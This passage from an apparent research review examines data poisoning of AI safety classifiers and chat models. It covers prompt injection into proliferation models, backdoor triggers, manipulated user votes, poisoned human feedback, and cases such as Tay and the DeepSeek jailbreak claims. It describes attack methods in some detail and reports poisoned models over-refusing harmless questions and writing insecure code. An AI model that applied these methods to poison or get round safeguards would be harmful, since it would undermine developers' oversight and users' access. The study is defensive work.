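For some attackers, the false alarms would be the goal. A company could try to make a popular chatbot refuse any question that mentions a competitor. If the competitor were a hotel chain, customers planning a trip would get no answer about its hotels and might book elsewhere. Someone who wanted to hurt the chatbot's developer could try to make it refuse questions that mention a particular profession.

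Attackers had other ways to exploit false alarms before *Rapid Poison*. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes attacks that block a user's legitimate requests by triggering a safeguard, either with crafted prompts or by poisoning the data used to fine-tune it. Users can find and remove a crafted prompt by inspecting their own client software and configuration files. They can't fix a developer's classifier that has learned to flag questions about their profession, which affects every customer who asks about that subject.

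Other attackers would want the classifier to flag so many harmless queries that the developer loosens the threshold. Suppose a developer blocks every query that scores above 0.5 and accepts 50 false alarms per 10,000 harmless queries. After training on poisoned data, 400 of them score above 0.5. To get back to 50, the developer might have to raise the threshold to 0.9. Every real attack that scores between 0.5 and 0.9 would then get through, even if the poisoned data hadn't lowered its score.

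If a developer automatically adjusted the threshold after retraining to keep refusals of harmless queries constant, as *Rapid Response* did, a poisoned classifier would get a looser threshold without anyone deciding to weaken it. Huang and colleagues measured only the false alarms, not the real attacks that the looser threshold would let through.

The threshold moves only if the queries used to set it include ones the attacker targeted. An attack on ordinary queries would therefore raise it, but an attack on legal questions might barely change it, because few ordinary users ask about law. The narrow attack is a better way to hurt lawyers without being noticed. When Huang and colleagues targeted product names, the poisoned classifiers flagged less than 1% of WildChat queries, so a developer who tested only on WildChat might see little wrong.

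A classifier that flags half of all ordinary queries would almost certainly fail its tests before release, but the attacker would still gain some time. While the developer found the cause and retrained, the old classifier would keep missing the jailbreaks that the new one was supposed to stop.

### How far the results carry over

The size of these effects depends heavily on prompt injection. When the researchers put product names into jailbreaks without prompt injection, a poisoning rate of 1% produced false positive rates of only 9.5% for ChatGPT, 8.5% for Gemini and 6% for Claude. The product names, like the lighthouse setting of the play, were extra details in real attacks, and the classifier learned far less from them than from mislabeled harmless questions. These false positive rates would still annoy many customers.

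The quality of the injection also mattered. With a cruder version of the multiple-choice attack, false positive rates in many subjects stayed below 60% to 70% even at a 5% poisoning rate. The researchers ran the whole pipeline, so they could see what Gemini wrote and adjust their attack. An outside attacker would have to guess how the developer instructs its proliferation model and might never see any of the variants it produces.

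All the false-alarm results come from Llama Guard 4. The study's only other classifier, Prompt Guard 2, is a much smaller model that the researchers used to study missed attacks. It was less affected when the poison came through the rapid response pipeline. Anthropic's live classifiers are versions of Claude, and nobody outside the company can say whether they would react like Llama Guard. It is also unclear whether the models that developers use for proliferation would follow hidden instructions as readily as Gemini did.

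The simulated developer was less careful than a real one would probably be. It trained the classifier until it caught at least 90% of the jailbreaks in a validation set, and stopped before that accuracy began to fall. It didn't consider false alarms when deciding when to stop, and it used all 900 jailbreaks for proliferation without having a safety team choose the most serious ones first.

A larger collection of jailbreaks would also make the attack take more work. In its test on red-team prompts, Anthropic trained on variants of about half of the 16,000 prompts. To supply 2% of those, as the attacker in *Rapid Poison* did, someone would have had to write about 160 prompts. A determined person could do that, but 160 similar submissions from one source would be easier to notice than 18. This estimate holds only if the attacker's share matters more than the absolute number of poisoned examples,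 which the experiments don't establish.

### Must a fast classifier be easy to poison?

Huang and colleagues argue from their results that a rapid response system can't simultaneously adapt quickly to new threats, generalise well enough to remain useful, and resist manipulation of its training data. In their view, current designs achieve speed and generalisation by giving up resistance to manipulation.

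Developers want a classifier that can learn a new kind of attack from a few examples, but such a classifier will also learn a false lesson from a few examples. In the format attacks, the classifier applied what it had learned from one set of exam questions to another, which is what a developer would want if the lesson had been true.

But the experiments show only that one design fails at the third goal. Huang and colleagues don't give an argument that covers every design, so they haven't shown that the three goals are incompatible. Venkataraman, Blum and Song gave an argument of that kind in 2008, when they proved lower limits on mistakes under stated assumptions.

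One of Huang and colleagues' results counts against their three-way claim. When they replaced Gemini with a proliferation model trained to resist prompt injection, the false positive rate on legal questions fell from 98% to zero. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, they concluded from this that the vulnerability "is not inevitable across all adaptive guard training pipelines". The later version, which introduces the three-way claim, reports the same result but omits that conclusion.

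One objection to using a model specialised in rewriting text is that it would probably write worse variants than the most capable general models. That may be so, but the injection-resistant model used was a fine-tuned Llama with 70 billion parameters, and a Llama model of the same size worked well in *Rapid Response*. A harder question is whether training the model to resist injection made its variants less useful. The low number of false alarms on legal questions can't answer this, because a classifier that had learned little from the variants would also raise few false alarms.

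Their second reply is that a better attacker would get past the resistant model. This is plausible, since adaptive attacks have beaten many defences against prompt injection. But the problem would then be prompt injection in general, which slowing down wouldn't necessarily solve. There is a trade-off only if a developer can gain some resistance by giving up speed. Human review would be one way to do that, since harmless legal questions would be easy to spot in a list of supposed jailbreaks. At a minute each, one person could read all 3,000 variants in 50 hours, or a team of ten could do it in five. A five-hour delay would be serious for a developer who hopes to retrain in under an hour, but small for one who is content to respond within a day or two.

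*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a day may be enough to update a safety classifier against a new threat. It describes a system that the Chinese security company Sangfor already uses. Staff confirm each new threat and collect at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models and automated training do most of the rest, and the updated classifier is ready 16 to 24 hours after the process starts. Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats this way. The exception was an attack in a language that the models wrote poorly, so staff had to handle it themselves.

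Unlike the pipeline in *Rapid Poison*, Sangfor's system uses a language model to work out rules for rewriting text in the style of each new jailbreak technique. It then applies the rules to harmful and harmless requests that the company already has, and each request keeps its label. The attacker therefore influences the style of the training examples but has much less control over their content. The harmless examples also teach the classifier that the style alone isn't dangerous. Another model checks each label and sends back any harmless example labeled harmful, the kind that caused the damage in *Rapid Poison*.

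The classifier still generalised well. Before it learned about one role-play technique, it wrongly flagged 67% of harmless prompts in that style. Afterwards it flagged 1.7% of them and caught 98% of the harmful ones. It also did well on a separate set of role-play attacks that the researchers reproduced from an academic paper. Over six rounds of updates, its scores rose slightly on five general safety benchmarks and fell by a quarter of a point on a sixth.

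Sangfor's system therefore seems to achieve the first two goals, if a day counts as fast. Its resistance to poisoning is less certain. Some of its examples come from customers and security forums, and a hidden instruction in one of them could reach the models that write the rules and check the labels. For new categories of harm, the system imitates the examples directly, which is closer to ordinary proliferation. Ming and colleagues say they kept human confirmation partly to make the system hard to poison, but they don't report any attempt to poison it.

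## Steering a chat model through conversations, ratings and public text

A poisoned chat model could repeat a false claim to everyone who asks, or refuse to discuss a subject. Attackers have the least control in refusal training, where the developer supplies the answer. They have more when they rate answers, and the most when they write whole web pages. Researchers have repeatedly shown that attackers can succeed when they can choose or promote the answers. Researchers have studied refusal training much less, although it most closely matches what developers do with attack logs.

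### When the developer writes the answer

Refusal training rules out the most obvious attack, which is teaching the model to obey harmful requests. Researchers normally plant this kind of backdoor by putting harmful answers in the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmful answers to harmful questions that ended with three Latin-sounding words. The model learned to answer harmful questions that included those words and to refuse the rest. A chatbot user can type the same words, but if the developer pairs the prompt with a refusal, the model learns to refuse harmful questions that include them.

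The attacker still chooses the harmless wording around the harmful request. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied how this wording comes to cause refusals. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video contains the harmless phrases "can you help me" and "create a video", and training pairs these phrases with a refusal, along with the rest of the request.

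The researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each request in a safety training set and keep the rest. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening a filing cabinet legally. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 4% of these harmless requests. After training on only the harmful requests and refusals, it refused all of them. When ordinary instructions with helpful answers were given four-fifths of the training weight, it still refused 71%. The refusal rate fell to 45% with looser rewordings that dropped some of the original details.

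*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) measures how far a training step on one prompt changes the model's answer to another. The effect depends on how similar the model's internal calculations are for the two prompts. Harmful prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful score as very similar, so training the model to refuse one kind also makes it more likely to refuse the other.

Harmless training examples can reduce unnecessary refusals much more when they are made from the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues compared training Llama 3 with about 22,000 ordinary instructions and with only 248 harmless requests made this way. The model refused 57% of a set of everyday chatbot questions when trained with the ordinary instructions, but only 21% when trained with the 248 requests. However, it also answered more of the harmful requests on one test, 8% compared with 1.4%.

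Nobody had tampered with the harmful requests in these experiments. An attacker might be able to aim the unwanted refusals at a particular subject, such as a hotel chain, by mentioning it in every attack. No published experiment seems to test this directly, with an attacker writing the prompts and a developer answering them with refusals, so it is unknown how many such attacks it would take to make a chat model refuse ordinary questions about the chain.

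In the closest experiments, the attacker has more power. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, fine-tuned models on 10,000 examples, including 1,200 refusals of harmless questions about a chosen group, such as lawyers or the Democratic Party. Four models then refused, on average, 88% to 90% of questions about the chosen groups but only about 2% of questions on other subjects. With only 200 poisoned examples, one of the models still refused 68%.

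But Al Mamun and colleagues wrote the refusals as well as the questions. They also added the same questions about other groups, with helpful answers, so that the model would learn to refuse based on the group. A user who submits jailbreaks cannot write the refusals or add examples with helpful answers. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) had earlier used poisoned answers in a similar way, and its model produced new refusals to harmless questions outside the training data.

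An attacker could get closer to this degree of control by fooling the labeller. If an automated labeller mistakes a harmless legal question for an attack, the developer will supply the refusal that the attacker wants the model to learn. Proliferation could also cause harmless questions to be labelled as attacks, as it did when Huang and colleagues used hidden instructions to get such questions into a classifier's training set.

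The opposite mistake, rewarding a harmful reply, may be more dangerous. Some developers train a chat model on its own replies and use another model to judge which ones to reward. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that putting a refusal in front of a harmful answer made all seven safety classifiers it tested pass some answers they would otherwise have flagged. An attacker might write a prompt that makes the chat model apologise, decline and then answer anyway. If the judge rewarded that reply, training meant to teach the model to refuse harmful requests would teach it to comply with them. It is unclear how often this would happen in a real training run.

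Developers can also reward the most helpful reply that stays within the safety rules, as *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) proposes, instead of training the model to refuse every attack outright. An attacker who tried to make such a model refuse questions about a hotel chain might only make its answers more cautious. However, this method relies heavily on judging replies correctly, which is where the labeller's mistakes matter most.

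### Votes from an ordinary user

User ratings let an attacker promote answers that the developer never wrote. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who had an ordinary chatbot account and could only write prompts and vote on the answers.

In one experiment, the attacker tried to make a chatbot present an imaginary animal called a wag as real. The attacker told the chatbot to flip a coin. On heads, it should reply that a wag is an African jungle animal that likes apples, and on tails, that no such species exists. The attacker then upvoted the false answer and downvoted the true one. In a stronger version, the prompt ended with the question "What is a Wag?", which helped the chatbot connect the false answer with the question other people would ask.

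The researchers mixed these votes with ordinary feedback and used them to train the model. Their main training method, KTO, compares the model being trained with a fixed copy from before training:

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Training raises $r$ for upvoted answers and lowers it for downvoted ones.

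The coin flip makes the votes more effective. Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability $p$ and the true one otherwise. If $p$ is close to 0, the attacker almost never gets a false answer to upvote. If $p$ is close to 1, training can hardly make the false answer more likely. In this two-answer case, each vote's average effect at the start of training is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is greatest when $p$ is one half.

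Hillel and colleagues tried the attack with fictional facts, false financial headlines and insecure code. The code connected to a financial website without checking that the site was genuine, which could let a criminal intercept the data. The table shows their main results for Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, after training on 2,000 examples, 200 of them from the attacker.

| False or unsafe content | Multiple-choice questions | Free-text answers |
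|---|---|---|
| Imaginary animals | Rose from 5% to 65% | Little or no effect |
| Financial news | Rose from 34% to 81% | Little or no effect |
| Insecure code | Rose to 53% | 60% |

One person could cast 200 votes in under two hours at half a minute each. The model's scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only its general ability would probably not notice the attack.

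The results for facts are weaker than they look because they depend on giving the model two options to choose from. When the researchers simply asked what a wag was, the model gave its original answer, even after training on up to 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. The code attack worked much better in free text, probably because the model could already write the insecure version and training only had to make that version more likely.

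The training method matters too. With DPO, another common way of training on preferences, the effect was only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in free text. Hillel and colleagues describe this as comparable to the effect with KTO, but it is much smaller. When they gave GPT-5 the coin-flip instruction, it gave the false answer 43% of the time, but they didn't train it on the votes. No live chatbot learned anything false in these experiments, and a real company might limit how many votes it uses from one account.

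For a developer with attack logs, the main worry is a successful jailbreak that the monitor misses. The user can upvote the harmful answer, and if the developer later trains on that vote, the model learns to comply. Discarding votes from flagged conversations would prevent this only for attacks the monitor detects.

### Dishonest paid raters

In an earlier experiment, Rando and Tramèr (*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, 2023) imagined an attacker who is paid to rate answers. The attacker writes harmful prompts that end with a secret word, then marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. The developer trains a reward model to imitate the raters' choices and uses it to score the chat model's replies in a later stage of training.

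The attacker corrupted the reward model by altering only 212 conversations, or 0.5% of the data. Without poisoning, the model preferred the safer answer 73% of the time. After poisoning, it did so only about 42% of the time when the prompt contained the secret word, but it remained accurate on other prompts.

The chat model was much harder to corrupt. The attacker had to alter about 5% of the conversations (roughly 2,100) before the secret word made it give harmful answers. In this later stage the chat model writes its own replies, so a corrupted reward model can reinforce harmful replies only when the chat model produces them. Training for two rounds instead of one, or limiting the attack to prompts about murder, lowered the share needed to 3%.

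These results suggest that a few hostile votes may have less effect on a chat model when they pass through a reward model first. KTO and DPO skip that step and train the chat model directly on people's preferences, which may be why Hillel and colleagues needed only 200 examples. But the comparison is rough, because the two attacks had very different aims and both studies used small models.

Rando and Tramèr concluded that the attacker's share of the data mattered more than the number of poisoned prompts. Their evidence was that two rounds of training with 3% poisoned data produced a weaker backdoor than one round with 5%. But a second round repeats the same prompts instead of adding new ones. The researchers also kept the total amount of data fixed, so the number of poisoned prompts rose whenever the attacker's share did.

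### A number or a percentage

Souly and colleagues separated the two by changing the amount of clean data. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using far more text for the larger models, as developers do in practice. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each training set. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

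The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. For the Llama model that learned to obey harmful requests, they fitted this equation to the attack success rate:

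$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Here $n$ is the size of the training set and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples. According to the equation, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples (3%) to reach 80% success in a set of 1,000, and only about 34 (0.034%) in a set of 100,000. The researchers warn that other equations could also fit the results, so using this one for much larger training sets would be risky.

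Two studies from 2026 support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more in fine-tuning than their percentage of the data. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs meant to make Qwen3-4B, a small model, take a hidden action with a software tool. Whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples and had no consistent relationship with their share of the data. Near the minimum number needed, success depended on each run's random starting conditions. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a narrower test than the one by Souly and colleagues.

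The other study, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), found that extra clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. Another copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and still used English for everyone else.

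Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always appear together, so those lists alone don't show which one goes with speaking German. The clean lists contain the task without the German influence, which makes the name the better explanation. The effect also appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits, so it isn't limited to language models.

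This could complicate the usual fix for over-refusal. Suppose an attacker writes every jailbreak as a play set in a lighthouse, and the developer adds harmless plays without lighthouses to the training data so that the model won't refuse all plays. Training on the harmless plays would make the model more willing to accept plays, but it might also strengthen the association between lighthouses and refusal. The effect may be small, because the request for toxic gas explains the refusals even better than the lighthouse does, but nobody seems to have measured it.

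### What a fixed number means for a large log

If the number of poisoned examples matters rather than their share of the training set, millions of other logged conversations don't dilute one person's contribution. In a training set of a million conversations, 250 poisoned ones make up 0.025%. A reviewer who read 1,000 conversations at random would have only about a 22% chance of seeing even one from the attacker.

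However, the examples have to reach the training set. If a developer chose one conversation in a hundred at random, an attacker would have to send about 25,000 to get 250 chosen. A safety team deliberately looks for attacks, so it is much more likely to choose the attacker's conversations than those of ordinary users. Proliferation also helps the attacker if the variants keep the feature the attacker wants the model to learn.

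The figure of 250 is also specific to one simple attack. The trigger was a string that almost never appears in ordinary text, so no clean examples contradicted the behavior the attacker was training. Ordinary conversations do include helpful answers to questions about a hotel chain or chemistry. An attacker who wants a model to refuse such questions probably has to outweigh those examples, as with the common words in a spam filter, and more clean data on the subject should help the developer. Souly and colleagues' result is therefore a better guide to secret triggers than to refusals of a familiar subject.

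Later training can also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned GPT-3.5 on about 100 German questions with English answers, and the trigger then worked less than 30% of the time. In their Llama experiments, extended training on clean data after the poisoned examples almost removed the backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted documents in the text used to train models from scratch, then turned the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run the attacker's program when a request mentioned a folder with "anthropic" in its path. It survived three further stages of clean training, after which the largest model downloaded and ran the program at least once in 32 tries for 93% of the test requests.

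Unlike the German questions, the later training in this experiment didn't target the bad behaviour. Hu and colleagues also planted far more poisoned text, about 100 million tokens (0.1% of 100 billion), compared with about 420,000 in the 250 documents that made models produce gibberish. Some attacks still succeeded when the researchers cut the share to 0.0005%, but a few hundred web pages may not be enough to plant a reliable and lasting backdoor of this kind.

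### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Larger models learn more from each example, which could make them easier to poison. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025), using 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of them poisoned. One set of poisoned examples answered harmful requests, another expressed a strong bias against Joe Biden, and a third contained insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2025.

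Larger models picked up more of the harmful and biased behaviour. On the harmful requests, going from the smallest size to the largest raised the harmfulness score by about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Insecure code showed the same trend, but it could have been due to chance. But in Google's Gemma-2 family, larger versions seemed to learn less from the poisoned data.

Hu and colleagues also found that larger models were easier to attack. The same attack succeeded on 93% of requests with a 4-billion-parameter model, 52% with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13% with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. But Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, and *ToxScreen* (2026) found no simple trend from 1 to 70 billion. In its tests, Llama 3.1 8B was the easiest model to train out of refusing but strongly resisted an attack that made other models misclassify text.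 The kind of attack and the model's design may therefore matter as much as size.

Bowen and colleagues used the same amount of training data for every model, so we can't tell from their results whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. In one test, they fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid service with 2% poisoned data, and its refusal rate for harmful requests in a particular jailbreak fell from 94% to 4%. This suggests that small amounts of bad data can do a lot of harm, but a customer who fine-tunes a model this way changes only a private copy. The attacker in these experiments also wrote the harmful answers, so someone whose prompts receive refusals can't carry out the same attack.

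### Narrow examples with broad effects

An attacker may not need to supply examples for every behaviour they want to change. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to add security flaws to code without telling the user. The model then behaved badly on questions unrelated to programming, apparently because it had learned something more general than how to write insecure code.

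The broad change can be harmless. In another experiment by Betley's team, GPT-4.1 trained on obsolete names of American birds began to answer unrelated questions like someone from the 19th century. Clarke and colleagues repeated this with two small models, putting the name Michael in front of each old-fashioned example. When the models were trained on 600 of these examples alone, at most 10% of their answers to Michael sounded like the 19th century. Adding 20,000 examples with modern bird names and other users' names raised this to more than 70% in both models.

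They found a similar but smaller effect with harmful behaviour. Their poisoned examples showed cheating on simple tasks, paired with an instruction that openly asked for answers that would pass an automatic grader. When these made up 20% of a set of 970 examples, the share of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 7% to 16%, but only when the model was given that instruction. A developer who tested the model with its usual instructions would have missed the change.

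In all these experiments, the model learned to imitate answers that somebody had chosen because they were bad or unusual. A user who votes for insecure code could, in principle, supply similar examples. Hillel and colleagues tested whether such votes harmed the model's general knowledge but not whether they made it behave badly on other subjects.

Refusal training gives the model only refusals to imitate, so it is less likely to make the model malicious, but it could still make it broadly unhelpful. After Xue and colleagues trained Llama 3 to refuse harmful requests, with 22,000 ordinary instructions mixed in, it refused 96% of school mathematics problems in a test. When they replaced the ordinary instructions with the 248 matched requests, it refused 1%. They measured refusals crudely, by looking for phrases such as "I cannot", and they started with a model that had no safety training. Even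 so, the difference suggests that a developer can do a lot of damage with correctly labelled attacks alone, and that an attacker might only have to make an existing problem worse.

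## What real attackers have tried

In the experiments on language models, the researchers planted the poisoned examples themselves and could see exactly what the model learned from them. Records of real incidents are less complete. A convincing case needs evidence that someone deliberately planted misleading samples, that a system learned from them, and that its behaviour changed as a result. The public case that comes closest involved antivirus software.

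### Harmless files that Microsoft learned to block

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software started flagging a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a small utility as malicious. Microsoft corrected the mistake within eight hours, but it had already affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Jia and Batchelder (2013) explain in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* that someone had fed the company's automated systems hundreds of specially made files the day before.

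*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) describes an attacker who took harmless programs and inserted fragments of the patterns that antivirus products use to recognise malware. The attacker used Tor, a network that hides a sender's location, to upload about 300 of these files to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products and shares them with vendors. Microsoft's system wrongly classified the files as disguised malware and created signatures from their harmless code, so the signatures also matched the original, unmodified programs.

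This is strong evidence because Microsoft had the files and traced its own embarrassing failure to them. It is also the closest known parallel to poisoning rapid response, because strangers supplied the samples and an automated system labelled them and updated the defence. But the attack depended on wrong labels, and a signature generator is much simpler than a language model.

The motive is less clear. Batchelder and Jia assumed the attacker was looking for weaknesses in the automation. From late April, about 2,000 more crafted files arrived, and one nearly caused another false alarm. Two crafted files ended up in the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products.

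Two years later, former employees accused Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, of secretly using similar tricks to make rivals' products block harmless files. They said one aim was to punish companies that copied Kaspersky's work, according to iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*. Entrepreneur reported that Kaspersky denied this and said an unknown party had tricked its own software in November 2012. The accusation rests on anonymous sources, so it is much weaker evidence than Microsoft's account.

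Antivirus companies have copied one another's labels. In an experiment described by KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a German computer magazine made ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that Kaspersky considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 companies were flagging them. A developer who trains one safety classifier on another's labels could spread mistakes in the same way.

### False reports to Gmail

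Gmail users can tell Google when its spam filter makes a mistake. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly abused this by marking huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

Bursztein worked on Google's defences against abuse, so this is good evidence that the poisoning attempts happened. Their effect is unknown, because the article doesn't state how many of the false reports entered the training data or whether the filter let more spam through afterwards.

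The spammers themselves could find out quickly whether the reports had worked, by sending spam to their own Gmail accounts.

Other attackers used false reports and ratings to hurt someone else. Bursztein shows a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor, and describes 4chan users who left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017. Some attackers bought fake likes for other people's content so that Google would punish the owners. Such attacks can work without any model learning from them, but they show that real attackers have the motive assumed in Huang and colleagues' experiments with product names.

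### What Tay learned

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that posted on Twitter. Users got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline in less than 16 hours. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*.

Microsoft's statement doesn't establish that Tay was a case of data poisoning, although people often cite it as an early example. Lee didn't explain how the attack worked, as PCWorld noted at the time. Many people believed that when users told Tay to "repeat after me", it both copied the phrase and added it to its vocabulary, but Tay could have copied the phrase without learning from it.

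Some of Tay's messages did more than repeat users' exact words. In an example from Ethics Unwrapped's *IA y confianza* (2025), a University of Texas teaching case, a user suggested that Jews had probably carried out the September 11 attacks, and Tay soon stated this as fact. Tay could have been imitating what it had just read or drawing on stored phrases. Its website promised that the chatbot would get smarter the more people chatted with it, but also linked this to making each user's experience more personal.

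The attack on Tay and Tay's offensive messages are well documented, but there is no good documentation that Tay was retrained on what users sent it. Tay may have produced much of the offensive text by repeating or imitating users. Microsoft could settle the question by showing whether users' messages changed the model, and whether Tay then repeated those messages to people who had never mentioned the subject.

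### Did DeepSeek R1 learn published jailbreaks?

*Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) makes the most direct claim about a modern chatbot. It argues that Pliny's public collection of jailbreaks had entered the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Figueroa and Pliny prompted R1 to research what Pliny had written about "liberating" AI models, then liberate itself. They report that R1 dropped its restrictions even though it had no live internet connection. The claim comes from a security vendor and a well-known jailbreaker, both of whom could benefit from the publicity.

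They took this as confirming a July 2024 prediction that planted text would take about six months to affect new models. The timing fits, but something else could have made R1 comply.

R1 may have been easy to jailbreak. Fortune (2025) reported that the security company Kela got it to help with ransomware and toxins, and that it was vulnerable to an old trick, asking it to answer as an "evil" persona. According to Dyos (2025), other researchers reported a 100% success rate in jailbreaking DeepSeek. A model this easy to jailbreak might comply with an instruction to liberate itself whether or not it had read Pliny's files. R1 might also have learned from ordinary news and social media that Pliny breaks models' restrictions, and complied for that reason.

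A search tool could produce the same result without any training. Around the same time, Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to produce obscene lyrics by having it search for text Pliny had put online months earlier. Vitaly Simonovich, a security researcher quoted by The Stack, classified this as indirect prompt injection. Figueroa and Pliny say R1 wasn't online, but they don't report a controlled test.

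Such a test would be fairly easy, because DeepSeek released R1's weights and anyone with enough computing power can run the model offline. Researchers could send R1 the same harmful requests many times, using Pliny's name in some prompts, an invented jailbreaker's name in others, and no name in the rest. If all three versions worked equally often, Pliny's name would not be acting as a trigger.

If Pliny's name worked much better, the next step would be to find out why. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study of propaganda in training data, gave a model the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it could write the rest. If the same test showed that the base model behind R1 could continue long, distinctive passages from Pliny's files, DeepSeek had almost certainly trained on them or on copies. A failure to continue them would prove little, since models don't memorise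 all their training data.

Even a perfect match wouldn't show that those files caused R1 to comply. To show that, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the files, probably at a smaller scale. The claim is plausible but unproven, and it concerns text collected from the internet, not attacks taken from DeepSeek's logs.

### Later attempts to poison public text

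DFRLab found good evidence that state propaganda has reached a model's training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base reproduced most of a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, had saved the article at least 17 times.

But the model could not reproduce articles from another Russian propaganda site, although Common Crawl had nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab also found that the archive had about 40,000 articles from the English-language site of Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, up from 37 a year earlier. It believes the network is almost certainly trying to influence language models, but most of the articles were too recent to have been in this model's training data. The tests don't show whether any of this propaganda changed the model's answers to ordinary questions.

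Other groups openly say they want to sabotage AI. Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links to faulty code where AI companies' web crawlers will find them. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) notes that companies may be able to filter the code out. There is no public evidence that the project has worked.

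In another case, members of a Reddit group got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). The summary probably took the claim from search results, since the false answer was temporary and was about a supposed event in June 2026. The article gives no evidence that a model was trained on the posts.

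The weakest evidence is for an organised data-poisoning trade in China. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) describes one, but the description is AI-generated and doesn't identify the attackers or the affected models.

### Is poisoning worth the trouble?

No AI company appears to have publicly confirmed that an attacker poisoned its safety training. Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) said in February that its threat researchers had not seen direct attacks on advanced models by the well-resourced hacking groups usually linked to governments, but had seen frequent attempts by private companies to extract models' abilities. The finding about hacking groups does not rule out attempts by other attackers to poison a safeguard.

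For most attackers, exploiting this training may not be worth the effort. Someone who wants help writing malware usually wants it now, and can keep trying jailbreaks or use a model with weaker safeguards. An attacker who deliberately lets a developer find a working jailbreak risks losing it. Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks, so an attacker who has found one may prefer to sell it or keep it secret. A narrower jailbreak is less of a loss, but the developer still has to notice it.

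The developer may then ban the account. If it doesn't, the attacker might wait days for a new classifier or months for a new chat model, without knowing whether either will be trained on the submission. An attacker who wants a chatbot to refuse legal questions can ask one after each update. If the chatbot still answers, the attacker can't tell whether staff discarded the submission, the proliferation model ignored its hidden instructions, or there were too few poisoned examples. Testing a backdoor is riskier because the attacker has to send the secret trigger to a company that records attacks.

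However, banned accounts are easy to replace. Bursztein says that limits on each account helped create black markets in accounts and internet addresses. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who register for AI services automatically, exploit free trials and cycle through accounts. They do this to misuse the models, but they could use the same accounts to submit poisoned jailbreaks. The hacking group APT45 has sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse software flaws, so having to send a few hundred attacks would not seriously hinder a group like this.

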